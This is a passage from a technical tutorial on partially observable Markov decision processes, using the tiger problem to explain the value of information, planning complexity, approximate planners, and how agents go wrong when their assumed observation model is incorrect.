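With two steps left, listening first is never worse than opening a door, and it is better even for an agent that is 97% sure where the tiger is. Opening a door moves the tiger at random, so an agent that opens first faces even odds on its last step. It can then do no better than listen, with no step left to use what it hears. If it listens first, it can use the sound to choose its last action. At a belief of 0.97, opening first earns 5.7 in total and listening first earns 6.6. Above 0.98, the two orders earn the same, because one more sound couldn't change the agent's choice of door.

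The same is true with three steps left. With four, the agent opens a door immediately if its belief in one side is above about 0.93. This leaves three steps for another round, enough to listen twice and open a door if the sounds agree. That round is worth 2.7 on average.

In the long run, the agent listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. The next table compares this rule with one that stops listening sooner and one that listens longer, for an agent that starts at even odds, plays forever and has a discount factor of 0.95.

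| Lead needed to open a door | Belief at that point | Average reward from the door | Average number of listens before it | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −73.6 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 16.3 |

An agent that acts on a lead of one does worse than an agent that never opens a door, which would get −20.

The comparison between leads of two and three is closer. After subtracting the penalty for listening, the agent earns 5.2 per door with a lead of three and 4.0 with a lead of two, so it should wait for three if the game ends after one door. If the game continues, a longer round delays the next one. A round takes 5.2 steps on average with a lead of three and 3.7 with a lead of two, so the agent earns 0.98 per step by waiting for three and 1.08 by waiting for two. So how sure an agent should be before it acts depends partly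 on what else it could do with the time.

### What information is worth

In the Bellman equation, listening has value only because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can expect more reward later. The equation includes no separate reward for being informed.

Suppose the agent is at even odds and has one action left that affects its reward, but can first hear some sounds without penalty. One such sound adds nothing to its expected reward, because its belief moves only to 0.85 or 0.15 and it would still rather listen than open a door. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745, in which case the agent opens a door and receives 6.7 on average. Otherwise it listens and receives −1. Its expected reward is 4.7, compared with −1 without the extra sounds, so the pair adds 5.7.

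The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof, which is short. Let U(a|o) be the expected value of action a given observation o. The two ways of deciding are worth:

- without looking: max_a Σ_o P(o) U(a|o)
- after looking: Σ_o P(o) max_a U(a|o)

An agent that observes before acting can pick a different action for each observation. It could also ignore the observation, so it can't expect to do worse than if it acted without observing. It expects to do strictly better if some observation with positive probability would make another action better than its original choice.

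The graph of the value function also shows why the theorem holds. An observation moves the agent's belief to one of several points, whose probability-weighted average is the original belief. Because the graph bends only upwards, the average value at those points is at least as high as the value at the original belief. This is true however many steps are left, so the theorem also covers free observations partway through a long POMDP.

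The idea is older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in a note that stayed unpublished for decades (Ramsey 1990, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*). Torsell found another forerunner in a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

Skyrms sets out several conditions that the theorem needs. Looking must not change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms's example of a violation is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, so someone who expects to panic at bad news may have a good reason not to open a letter that might contain it.

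The result also depends on how the agent values actions. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which counts what an action is evidence for as well as what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. Someone has put a million dollars in the box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. An evidential agent would turn down a free look into the box, because it foresees that it would take both after looking, whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty. This can't happen in a POMDP, where a prediction of the agent's policy doesn't affect the hidden state.

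"Expected" here means expected under the agent's own probabilities. Even with the right model, an agent that starts at even odds will hear the tiger on the wrong side twice about one time in 44 and open the tiger's door. If Ô is wrong, the guarantee covers only what the agent thinks it will gain, and free information can make it worse off on average.

### What exact planning costs

Updating a belief is usually easier than computing the best way to act on it. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun note in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) that robots can update beliefs over a million states in real time, but that computing an exactly optimal policy seems infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

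The difficulty is that the number of candidate plans grows exponentially with the number of observations. To build plans that are one step longer, a simple solver combines each possible first action with every way of assigning an existing plan to each observation. With five useful plans, three actions and two observations, that makes 3 × 5² = 75 candidates. With 15 observations, it makes 3 × 5¹⁵, or about 92 billion. The solver can discard most of them, but only after generating them. Kaelbling and colleagues developed the witness algorithm, which avoids generating them all, but still found it impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

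A better algorithm would probably not remove the difficulty altogether. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems.

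If the agent can see the state, the problem can be solved quickly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning with no observations at all is NP-complete, which is thought to be easier than the PSPACE-complete problem of planning with partial observations. Observations help the agent but seem to make planning harder, because a plan that reacts to them is a tree, which may be too large to write down. A blind agent's plan is just a list of actions, which is short and easy to check. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that unlimited computation beforehand would most likely not help, because the agent might still be unable to run the optimal policy efficiently.

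Over an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether some policy's value reaches a given threshold. When rewards are discounted, a program can still approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy by planning for enough steps. But if the optimal value exactly equals the threshold, no amount of further approximation will show whether a policy reaches it.

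Some infinite-horizon problems have a simple solution. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose value functions have finitely many linear pieces. The tiger problem has an optimal policy of this kind.

### When observations are informative

These are worst-case results, and the hard cases may not look much like the problems people care about. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out that the agent in one of the classic hardness proofs learns nothing about the hidden state. They ask what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative.

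Their condition requires a fixed g above 0 such that, for any two beliefs b and b', the distance between the observation probabilities they predict is at least g times the distance between the beliefs. The distance between the beliefs is Σ|b(s) − b'(s)|, and the distance between the observation probabilities is measured the same way. (Golowich and colleagues write γ for g, but here γ is the discount factor.) A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has g = 0.5. Listening for the tiger has g = 0.7, but the full tiger problem fails the condition because the sound after opening a door is uninformative.

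Even when every two states produce different observations, g can be 0. Suppose a close car, a middling car and a far car each produce a different mix of images, but the middling car's mix is exactly the same as that of a car equally likely to be close or far. The driver then can't use the images to distinguish certainty that the car is middling from a belief split evenly between close and far, so g is 0. Golowich and colleagues showed that planning can remain hard under the weaker condition that only requires individual states to produce different observations.

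When the condition holds, old information quickly stops mattering. If an agent replaces its belief with a uniform one and then updates as usual, the expected distance between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most S(1 − g⁴)ᵗ, where S is the number of states. This bound requires no assumption about the transitions, unlike the earlier result on filter stability.

The agent can therefore plan using only its last L actions and observations, where L grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. With A possible actions and O possible observations, the planner has to consider only about (OA)ᴸ histories. Its running time is quasipolynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a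 common conjecture about how hard logic puzzles are to solve.

This helps explain why planning is sometimes feasible, but it isn't yet practical because the exponent in the running time contains 1/g⁴, which is 16 for the sensor that is right half the time and 10,000 for a sensor with g = 0.1.

A designer may have several candidate models and not know which is right. For this case, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result whichever candidate is true. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so in this sense it is no harder than planning with one model. The agent may have to randomise, which never helps in an ordinary POMDP, but with n candidates it needs to mix at most n deterministic policies. Their solver was much faster than the only earlier one on standard test problems.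 The guarantee does not apply if the true model is not among the candidates.

### How practical planners cope

The approximation that requires the least computation is QMDP, from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). It first solves the problem as if the agent could see the state, which gives a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. The agent then picks the action with the highest average value under its belief, Σ b(s)Q(s,a). Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that this assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so QMDP can't produce a policy that takes actions to gain information.

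In the standard tiger problem, this does no harm. With γ = 0.95, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 200. QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189. Opening a door at even odds is worth only −45 + 190 = 145, so the agent listens. It keeps listening until its belief passes 0.90, which happens once it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. This is the optimal policy.

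But it listens only because listening has the smallest immediate penalty. Suppose we add a fourth action, waiting, which has no penalty and produces no sound. QMDP values waiting at 190, one more than listening. At even odds the agent now waits forever, because it never learns anything that would change its choice. It earns 0, when it could have earned 19.4 by listening.

Point-based value iteration, the method of Pineau and colleagues, does account for information. It saves computation by looking for good plans at a limited set of beliefs instead of all of them. For each belief in the set, it keeps the best plan. It then builds longer plans from the stored ones, as an exact solver would, but again keeps only one for each belief. The number of stored plans therefore never exceeds the number of beliefs in the set.

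Each stored plan also works at other beliefs, where its line gives a value the agent can be sure of reaching. The result is good if the set contains beliefs close to those the agent will have. Pineau and colleagues add beliefs to the set as they go, taking into account the distances between them, and prove a limit on the error. Their method handled problems with about a thousand states. It suits the tiger problem especially well, because an agent that starts at even odds and waits for a lead of two can have only five beliefs.

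POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, doesn't try to find a full policy in advance. Before each real action, it plays out many imaginary games from the current belief:

1. It draws a possible hidden state from a collection of particles.
2. It simulates actions and observations from that state, recording the average result of each action after each imagined history.
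3. It tries promising actions more often, while still giving some attention to those it has rarely tried.
4. After enough games, the agent takes the action with the best average. It then keeps only the simulated histories that match what it really observes.

POMCP needs a simulator of the world but no table of probabilities, so it can handle problems with far too many states to list. It can accept a lower immediate reward to gain information, because the simulated agent also has to act on what it has observed. It has the weaknesses described earlier for particle filters, and it may miss a valuable plan if it runs too few simulations.

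A finite-state controller chooses actions without tracking a belief. It has a fixed set of memory states, each of which specifies an action and the next memory state for each possible observation. For the tiger problem, five are enough: no lead, a lead of one on either side, and a lead of two on either side. The agent listens in the first three and opens a door in the other two, after which it returns to "no lead". Kaelbling and colleagues extracted this controller automatically from the solution to the belief MDP.

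An agent following this controller behaves optimally when it starts from even odds, even though it stores no probabilities and never uses Bayes' rule, because the designer has done the probability theory beforehand. If hearing is only 65% reliable, so that the agent needs a lead of five, the controller needs 11 memory states. For some POMDPs, no finite number of memory states is enough.

A designer can also make planning easier by fixing the number of memory states and looking for the best controller of that size. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) found in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that this problem is still intractable, although further restrictions on the problem or the controller can make it much easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places a related problem, finding the best policy with a short description, in a complexity class between NP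 and PSPACE.

### Does a real agent solve a POMDP?

Researchers sometimes claim that a person, an animal or a program "solves a POMDP". If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, the complexity results rule out the most ambitious version of this claim, that the agent finds the exact optimum in whatever POMDP it meets. They don't rule out optimal behavior in a particular task, such as the tiger problem, a POMDP that can be played perfectly by counting to two.

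For the same reason, optimal behaviour is weak evidence that an agent has beliefs and plans with them. In the standard game, an observer couldn't tell the five-state controller from an agent that updates probabilities and solves the Bellman equation. To distinguish them, the observer would have to change the game, for example by telling both at the start that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.9. After one sound from the left, the agent that updates probabilities will reach 0.98 and open the right-hand door. The controller, built for even odds, can't use the information and will wait for another sound.

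Optimal behaviour also does not reveal which observation model the agent assumes. With γ = 0.95, waiting for a lead of two is the best rule whether the agent thinks its hearing is 85% or 95% reliable. Agents with these two beliefs therefore act identically, although they expect very different rewards.

Giving up reward for information is more revealing. If the agent can wait without losing reward but gives some up to hear a sound, it isn't following QMDP. If it waits, the observer can't conclude that it plans badly, because it may plan well but assume, rightly or wrongly, that the sounds are unrelated to the tiger.

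## When the assumed observation model is wrong

As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, beliefs are a reliable guide to reward only if the agent computes them from correct observation and transition models. If the agent has the right transition model but updates its belief with a wrong observation model Ô instead of the true model O, the probabilities in the new belief still sum to 1, so it looks no different from a correct one. But the observations still follow O, and each update can add a new error to the belief. These errors may fade, or they may build up until the agent is certain of something false.

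### Where the belief ends up

Take a hidden state that stays the same, like the tiger's position while the agent listens, and call the real state s*. For any two candidate states s₁ and s₂, an observation o adds ln(Ô(o|s₁)/Ô(o|s₂)) to the log-odds of s₁ against s₂. The world produces o with probability O(o|s*), so the average change per observation is

Σ_o O(o|s*) ln(Ô(o|s₁)/Ô(o|s₂)) = D(s₂) − D(s₁)

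Here D(s) = Σ_o O(o|s*) ln(O(o|s*)/Ô(o|s)), which is the KL divergence from the real observation probabilities to the ones the agent expects in state s. (The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting ln O(o|s*) inside the sum.) D(s) is small when the two sets of probabilities are close.

The log-odds therefore drift towards whichever state has the smaller D. Over many independent observations, the average change settles near this value, so the log-odds grow without limit. If a single state has the smallest D and the agent gave it some probability at the start, the agent's belief in that state approaches 1. Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966.

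If Ô is correct, D(s*) is zero and the agent's belief converges on the true state, unless another state produces exactly the same signals. If Ô is wrong, the belief converges on the state whose signal distribution under Ô best fits the data, which may not be the true state. The agent becomes certain in both cases, so its growing confidence is not evidence that its model is right.

Two states can also tie for the smallest D. The log-odds between them then have zero average drift, but each observation still moves them, and they wander further and further from zero in both directions. The agent spends most of its time almost certain of one state or the other, and its belief occasionally switches between the two.

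### Too confident or not confident enough

The next three cases apply this to the tiger problem. They are the author's arithmetic from the rules of the game, not published results.

In the first, the agent assumes that its hearing is right 85% of the time when it is really right 65% of the time. If the tiger is on the left, D(left) is 0.12 and D(right) is 0.64, so the log-odds drift towards the left by 0.52 per listen. The direction is right, but the drift is much too fast, since correct updates would give only 0.19. The agent opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. By then it gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on that side, while the correct figure is 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), or 0.78. It expects to earn 6.7 from opening the door but loses 14.7 on average.

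In the reverse error, hearing is 85% reliable but the agent assumes 65%. The agent waits for a lead of five, which takes 7.1 listens on average instead of 2.7. When it opens a door, it believes it has a 96% chance of being right, but its real chance is above 99.9%.

The table gives the total discounted reward in the repeated game. The discount factor is 0.75, for which a lead of two is best with 85% hearing and a lead of five with 65% hearing. (At 0.95, an agent with 65% hearing would do very slightly better with a lead of six.)

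| True reliability | Assumed reliability | Lead needed to open a door | Total the agent expects | Total it really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 2 | 1.9 | −12.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 5 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 5 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

An agent that only listened would get −4, so the overconfident agent would do better if it never opened a door. Compared with the best possible policy for the same hearing, overconfidence lowers the reward by 8.6 and underconfidence lowers it by 4.0. Overconfidence does more harm here because the penalty for finding the tiger is large, but underconfidence could do more harm in a game where delay was the main danger. The underconfident agent also gets more reward than it expects, so it will never discover its mistake through disappointing results.

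### When free information does harm

Good's theorem covers only what the agent expects to gain from free information. A small change to the tiger problem shows how much an agent with a wrong Ô can actually lose.

Suppose the agent makes a single decision and can also walk away, which earns 0. Without any sounds, opening a door is worth −45 on average, so the agent walks away. Now suppose it gets two free sounds and still assumes its hearing is 85% accurate, when it is really 65%. It plans to open a door if the sounds agree and to walk away otherwise, and it values this plan at 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = +5.0. The plan's true value is 0.4225 × 10 − 0.1225 × 100 = −8.0, so the agent does worse on average with the sounds than without them.

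An agent with the correct model would ignore the sounds, because two that agree raise its belief to only 0.78, and opening a door isn't worthwhile until that belief reaches 0.91. The overconfident agent could ignore them too, but it calculates that it shouldn't.

A penalty for listening does not protect the agent. If it can keep listening at a penalty of 1 per sound, the best plan under its own model is to wait for a lead of three, with an expected gain of 5.2. The plan actually loses 12.2 on average, and more than half of that loss comes from the listening penalty.

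A wrong observation model does harm only if it changes what the agent does. With two free sounds, an agent that assumes its hearing is 85% reliable does better than it would without the sounds, as long as its true reliability is above 76%. At 76%, it does equally well with or without them.

### An echo

In both cases so far, the agent would eventually have learned the truth by listening more, but this is no longer so if the signal is biased.

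Suppose an echo makes the agent hear the tiger on the left 60% of the time when the tiger is on the right. When the tiger is on the left, the agent still hears it there 85% of the time. The agent doesn't know about the echo and assumes it hears the correct side 85% of the time in both cases. If the tiger is on the right, each listen moves the log-odds towards the left by an average of (0.60 − 0.40) × 1.73 = 0.35. In the general result, D(left) is 0.18 and D(right) is 0.53, so the wrong state fits the observations better.

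An agent that knew about the echo could still find the tiger from the sounds. It would treat a sound from the left as weak evidence for the left, shifting its log-odds by ln(0.85/0.60) = 0.35, and a sound from the right as stronger evidence for the right, shifting them by ln(0.40/0.15) = 0.98. On average, its log-odds would move towards the right by 0.18 per listen.

After 20 listens with the tiger on the right, a typical agent has heard 12 sounds from the left and 8 from the right. Two agents can apply Bayes' rule correctly to these same sounds and reach opposite conclusions. The agent that ignores the echo assigns a probability of 0.999 to the tiger being on the left, while the agent that allows for the echo assigns a probability of 0.975 to it being on the right.

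Waiting for more evidence makes this worse. When the tiger is on the right, an agent that waits for a lead of two opens the tiger's door 69% of the time, and one that waits for a lead of five opens it 88% of the time.

### Kinds of error

The table sorts six common errors in an assumed observation model by how they affect the belief as observations accumulate.

| Error | Example | Effect of more observations |
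|---|---|---|
| Wrong reliability | The agent takes 65% hearing for 85% | The belief reaches the truth, too fast or too slowly |
| Correlated signals counted as independent | Every sound repeats once, and the agent counts both | The belief reaches the truth too fast |
| Constant offset | A mirror makes every car look 2 m farther away | The belief settles on a wrong value |
| Ignored delay | Each sound reaches the agent one listen late | The belief is wrong after every change, then recovers |
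| Selected signals taken as unselected | A companion passes on only sounds from the left | The belief can settle on the wrong state |
| Missing state | There is no tiger | The belief settles on the best fit among the listed states, or wanders |

The entries for wrong reliability and correlation hold for the tiger problem, where the error changes the strength of the evidence but not its direction. If the true reliability is below one half and the agent assumes it is above, every sound moves the belief the wrong way. With more than two states, an error in strength alone can make a false state fit the observations best.

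Correlated observations can mislead the agent after a single sound. If every sound repeats and the agent counts the repeat as new evidence, it reaches a lead of two and its belief rises to 0.97. The correct belief is still 0.85, and opening a door at that belief loses 6.5 on average.

A constant offset in the readings leaves the agent confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose the driver's initial belief about a fixed distance has a variance of 4 m², each reading has a noise variance of 1 m², and every reading is 2 m too long. After 100 readings, the driver's estimate is 2 m off, but the belief's standard deviation is about 10 cm, so the true distance is 20 standard deviations from the estimate.

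Ignoring a delay does harm only when the hidden state changes, as it does when the tiger moves. If each sound arrives one listen late, the first sound after the agent opens a door belongs to the previous round, but the agent counts it as evidence about the new one. Its chance of being right at a lead of two falls from 0.97 to 0.91, and the average reward for opening a door falls from 6.7 to 0.1.

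Selective reporting can mislead an agent even if every signal it receives is genuine. Suppose the tiger is on the right, and a companion who hears correctly 85% of the time listens 20 times but reports only the sounds from the left. The companion will make about three reports. An agent that treats them as the only sounds gives the left a probability of 0.995. If it knew the companion's rule and the number of listens, it would count the 17 silences as sounds from the right and be practically certain the tiger was there. The agent mistakenly uses the probability of a sound where it needs the probability of a report. Experimenters have tested whether people make this error and whether they neglect correlation between signals.

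If the model omits the true state, every state the agent can choose is wrong. Suppose both rooms are empty and the noise comes from pipes, so that each sound is equally likely to come from either side. Neither listed state then fits the sounds better on average, but the agent still reaches a lead of two after an average of four listens and gives one side a probability of 0.97. It could detect the error by checking its predictions against its record, because it expects 74.5% of pairs of sounds to agree and only half do. Bayes' rule alone doesn't require this check.

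### When the hidden state keeps changing

When the hidden state can change, older observations have less effect on the current belief, and so do any errors they introduced. If the tiger swaps sides with probability 0.1 before each sound, an agent that assumes 85% reliability can never be more than 97.7% sure of either side, however many sounds agree. The echo can still mislead this agent, but it can't make it certain, and a few sounds from the right will reverse its belief.

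Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model Robustness of Finite State Nonlinear Filtering over the Infinite Time Horizon*, proved a general result of this kind. In their setting, a hidden state jumps between finitely many values in continuous time, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the state plus random noise. The agent may be wrong about the initial probabilities, the jump rates and the way the signal depends on the state. The expected squared distance between its belief and the correct one is then at most

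C₁ × (error in the initial belief) + C₂ × (error in the observation function) + C₃ × (error in the jump rates)

at every time, however long the process runs. The result requires that the state can jump directly from any value to any other, both in the world and in the agent's model, and that neither initial belief rules anything out.

The proof treats using a wrong model as using the right one and making a new error at every step. As in Boyen and Koller's argument about factored beliefs, the total error stays bounded because old errors fade as new ones are added. In continuous time there are no separate steps to sum over, and a wrong observation function turned out to be the hardest part to handle.

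This bound goes to zero for the whole infinite run as the agent's model approaches the true one, so a small enough model error causes only a small mistake. A large error, such as the echo, may still cause a serious mistake within the bound.

#### A wrong prior is a different problem

In the long run, the first term of Chigansky and van Handel's bound disappears and the other two remain. A wrong Ô introduces error at every observation, whereas a wrong initial belief introduces it only once, and the world's random changes gradually remove it.

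The standard tiger problem shows the same contrast without any mixing. An unjustified initial belief of 0.9 creates an error of 2.20 in the log-odds, which never grows. When the tiger is on the right, ignoring the echo adds an error of 0.53 with each listen, so the total exceeds 2.20 after five listens and keeps growing.

McDonald and Yüksel (2021), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability*, studied how much worse an agent does with a wrong prior when its transition and observation models are right. They split the agent's total cost at some step n. The steps after n form a new decision problem, in which the agent's current belief is its prior and the correct belief is the true prior. If the two beliefs have converged by then, the agent goes on almost as well as if it had started with the right prior, so the loss comes mainly from the early steps.

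They conclude that if the optimal cost is the same for every prior, a wrong prior does not increase the agent's cost. This makes sense for an agent that minimises its average cost over an endless run, where a few bad decisions at the start do not affect the average. No such argument applies to a wrong Ô, because the agent's belief need not approach the correct one.

#### Informative observations

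*The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, relies on informative observations instead of mixing. The paper presents this as an advantage because a designer can often buy better sensors but usually can't make the world change more randomly. The quantity called g earlier measures how informative the observations are, with higher values for more informative ones.

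Their argument follows the KL divergence from the correct belief b to the agent's belief b̂. Let ε_O be the largest KL divergence, over all states, from the true observation probabilities to the assumed ones. After one observation, the expected divergence between the beliefs is at most

(old divergence) + ε_O − KL(O(·|b) ‖ Ô(·|b̂))

where O(·|b) stands for the correct prediction of the next observation and Ô(·|b̂) for the agent's prediction. Each observation can therefore add an error of up to ε_O, but it also corrects the belief, and the correction is larger the worse the agent's prediction was. If g is above zero, beliefs that are far apart lead to different predictions. Provided that ε_O is small, a large gap therefore tends to shrink.

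The echo shows what happens when ε_O is not small. When the tiger is on the right and the agent is almost certain it is on the left, each sound adds 0.53 to the gap and removes only 0.18, so the gap grows by 0.35 per listen, the drift calculated above.

Even-Dar and colleagues also had to change the update. An agent with a slightly wrong model can give a possible state such a small probability that the probability never recovers, so after each update they mix the belief with a little of the uniform distribution. With two states, this is the same as assuming that the state changes more often than it does. For example, a mixing weight of 0.2 has the same effect as assuming that the tiger swaps sides with probability 0.1. Mixing limits the damage from a wrong model, but it makes the belief less accurate when the model is right.

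With this change, they proved that the expected divergence eventually falls to about

(1/g) × ln(N/ε_U) × √(2ε)

or below, from any initial belief. N is the number of states, ε_U is the mixing weight, and ε = ε_T + ε_U ln N + 3g√ε_O combines the errors in the transition model, the mixing and the observation model.

The guarantee is numerically weak. For a tiger agent that hears correctly 85% of the time but assumes 80%, knows that the tiger stays put, and mixes with a weight of 0.01, the bound is 4.8. The mixing alone keeps the divergence below ln 200, or 5.3, whatever the agent hears. So the theorem identifies what keeps errors from building up, but it doesn't show that this agent's belief will be accurate.

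### From wrong beliefs to lost reward

A designer usually cares less about the belief than about the reward it leads to. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity of Filter Kernels and Robustness Bounds*, bound the loss of an agent that computes the best policy for a wrong model and then uses it in the real world. Their bound has the form

loss ≤ C × (error in the transition model + error in the observation model)

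The constant C has an explicit formula. It grows with how much the hidden state affects the reward, and as 1/(1 − γ)² when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Earlier work had mostly shown only that the loss goes to zero as the errors do. An explicit bound is useful when a designer introduces the error on purpose, for example by rounding a continuous sensor reading to a finite set of values, and needs to know how fine the rounding has to be.

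The result requires the transitions to blur the differences between states to some extent. The standard tiger problem fails this condition, but it is met if the tiger swaps sides with probability 0.3 at every step and makes a sound whatever the agent does. If the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and γ = 0.95, C is about 2.4 million. No policy in this version can do more than 2,200 worse than the best one, so the bound is informative only if the assumed reliability is within about 0.0005 of the true one.

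The size of the error also depends on how it is measured. Demirci and colleagues add up the differences in probability between the assumed and true models over all observations. A noiseless distance sensor that reads one millimetre too long never gives the reading that a correct sensor would give in the same state, so its error by this measure is as large as possible. If the sensor had a metre of random noise, the same one-millimetre offset would produce only a very small error.

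#### How much error a policy can take

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, start from the other end. They take a finished policy and a loss that the designer is willing to accept, and compute the largest error in the observation model that keeps the loss within that limit. The method has two parts:

1. For a given size δ, every observation probability may change by up to δ. The program finds the combination of changes that makes the policy perform worst.
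2. A larger δ can't improve the worst case. The program can therefore find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

In the tiger problem, the optimal policy loses 5% of its value at δ = 0.0031 and 85% at δ = 0.0469. The lead-of-two rule with γ = 0.95 gives the same figures. For example, if hearing is 80.3% reliable instead of 85%, the total falls from 19.4 to 2.9. These figures are much more useful than the general bounds because the calculation uses the actual policy and rewards.

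Other problems tolerate much larger errors in the observation model. In one case study, a rover can take a short corridor, which may contain impassable sand, or a longer safe route. It chooses after taking noisy measurements of the size and texture of the grains. If the designer accepts a 20% loss of value, the observation probabilities can be off by 0.2. Kraske and colleagues simulated the worst case 10,000 times. The wrong measurements only made the rover take the long route more often when the corridor was passable, and it still arrived, but they also sent it into the sand more often when the corridor was impassable.

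They also compared two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. Each policy accepts roughly one faulty part in a hundred when used with the machine it was designed for. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error, so designing for a bad sensor gives some protection here, as it did for the underconfident tiger agent.

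The worst case also depends on whether the error can change with the history of the run. An error that can change may mislead the policy when it matters most. In a simplified version of the rover problem with an acceptable loss of 10%, the tolerance was 0.101 for errors that can change and 0.108 for errors that stay fixed. In the tiger problem, the two tolerances were almost the same.

These tolerances apply to errors around the designer's model, and the method assumes that an error never produces an observation the designer thought impossible in that state. The tolerances also don't measure the size of the real error, which someone has to find by comparing Ô with the world.

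### Can the agent learn its own observation model?

The agent could instead start out unsure how reliable its hearing is and learn this as it listens. The designer can make the unknown reliability part of the hidden state, like the wind speed for the Mars rover, so that a state is a pair such as "tiger on the left, hearing 85% reliable". The ordinary belief update then revises the agent's beliefs about the tiger's location and its own hearing at the same time, and Good's theorem applies again, relative to the larger model.

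This can work even if the agent never sees the tiger, because reliable sounds agree with each other more often. Two sounds in the same round agree with probability 0.745 if hearing is 85% reliable and 0.545 if it is 65% reliable. If the agent's hearing is really 85% reliable and it keeps listening to one tiger, each listen adds about 0.10 to the log-odds of 85% against 65%, so it takes around 30 listens to reach odds of 20 to 1. In the standard game, those listens lose as many points as three correct doors gain, though the agent can use what it learns in every later round.

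However, two sounds that are each 35% reliable agree with probability 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, the same as two sounds that are each 65% reliable. The ambiguity remains in longer series, because "tiger on the left, hearing 65% reliable" and "tiger on the right, hearing 35% reliable" give the same probability to every possible series of sounds. If the agent starts with even odds on the tiger's side, no amount of listening will tell it whether its hearing is better or worse than chance.

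Most agents will assume that their hearing is better than chance. That may be a good assumption, but the sounds provide no evidence for it. To test it, the agent needs other evidence, such as seeing what was behind the door it opened. If the agent chooses a side after hearing two more sounds in its favor than against it, it will be right 78% of the time with 65% hearing but only 22% of the time with 35% hearing. Each door therefore changes the odds between these two hearing accuracies by a factor of 3.4, but opening the wrong one carries a penalty of 100. An outsider with better information about the state can more easily determine whether the agent's hearing is better than chance, which is part of the idea behind assistive software like that of Reddy and colleagues.

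Learning also works only within the set of models that the designer has included. Suppose the room has the echo, and the agent treats its hearing reliability as unknown but the same on both sides. With the tiger on the right, 60% of the sounds come from the left. The pair "tiger on the left, hearing 60% reliable" fits this perfectly, so by Berk's result the agent comes to believe both the wrong state and the wrong reliability. Before it started learning, the agent expected 85% of the sounds to come from one side and might have noticed the mismatch, but its learned model predicts exactly the 60% it observes.

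More rounds would help, because the share of sounds from the left would be about 85% in some rounds and 60% in others, which no single reliability can explain. But the agent can use this difference only if its model allows the two sides to have different reliabilities. A designer can keep adding possibilities like this, but each one makes the belief larger and planning harder, and makes it more likely that several explanations fit the data equally well.

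### Actions that hide the error

Besides affecting the agent's beliefs and rewards, a wrong model can affect its data, because the agent uses the model to choose actions, and those actions determine what it observes.

Suppose the agent can stand at either door and hears a sound at every step, with no penalty for listening. Its hearing is 85% reliable at the left-hand door and 55% reliable at the right-hand door, where the wall is thicker. The agent assumes that its hearing is equally reliable at both doors and better than chance, but it can learn how reliable it is. Standing at the right-hand door takes slightly less effort, so the agent starts there.

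The agent soon learns, correctly, that its hearing at that door is 55% reliable. It now needs a lead of 12 before opening a door is worthwhile, which takes about 100 sounds on average. At the left-hand door, it would need a lead of two, which takes fewer than three sounds on average. But its model implies that moving would make no difference to what it hears, so it stays where it is, and everything it hears there agrees with the model. If it had started at the left-hand door, it would have learned that its hearing there is 85% reliable, and could have gone on believing that this was true everywhere.

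The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave a general account of such situations in 2016. In what they call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, two things are true together:

- The agent's policy is the best one, given its belief about which model is right.
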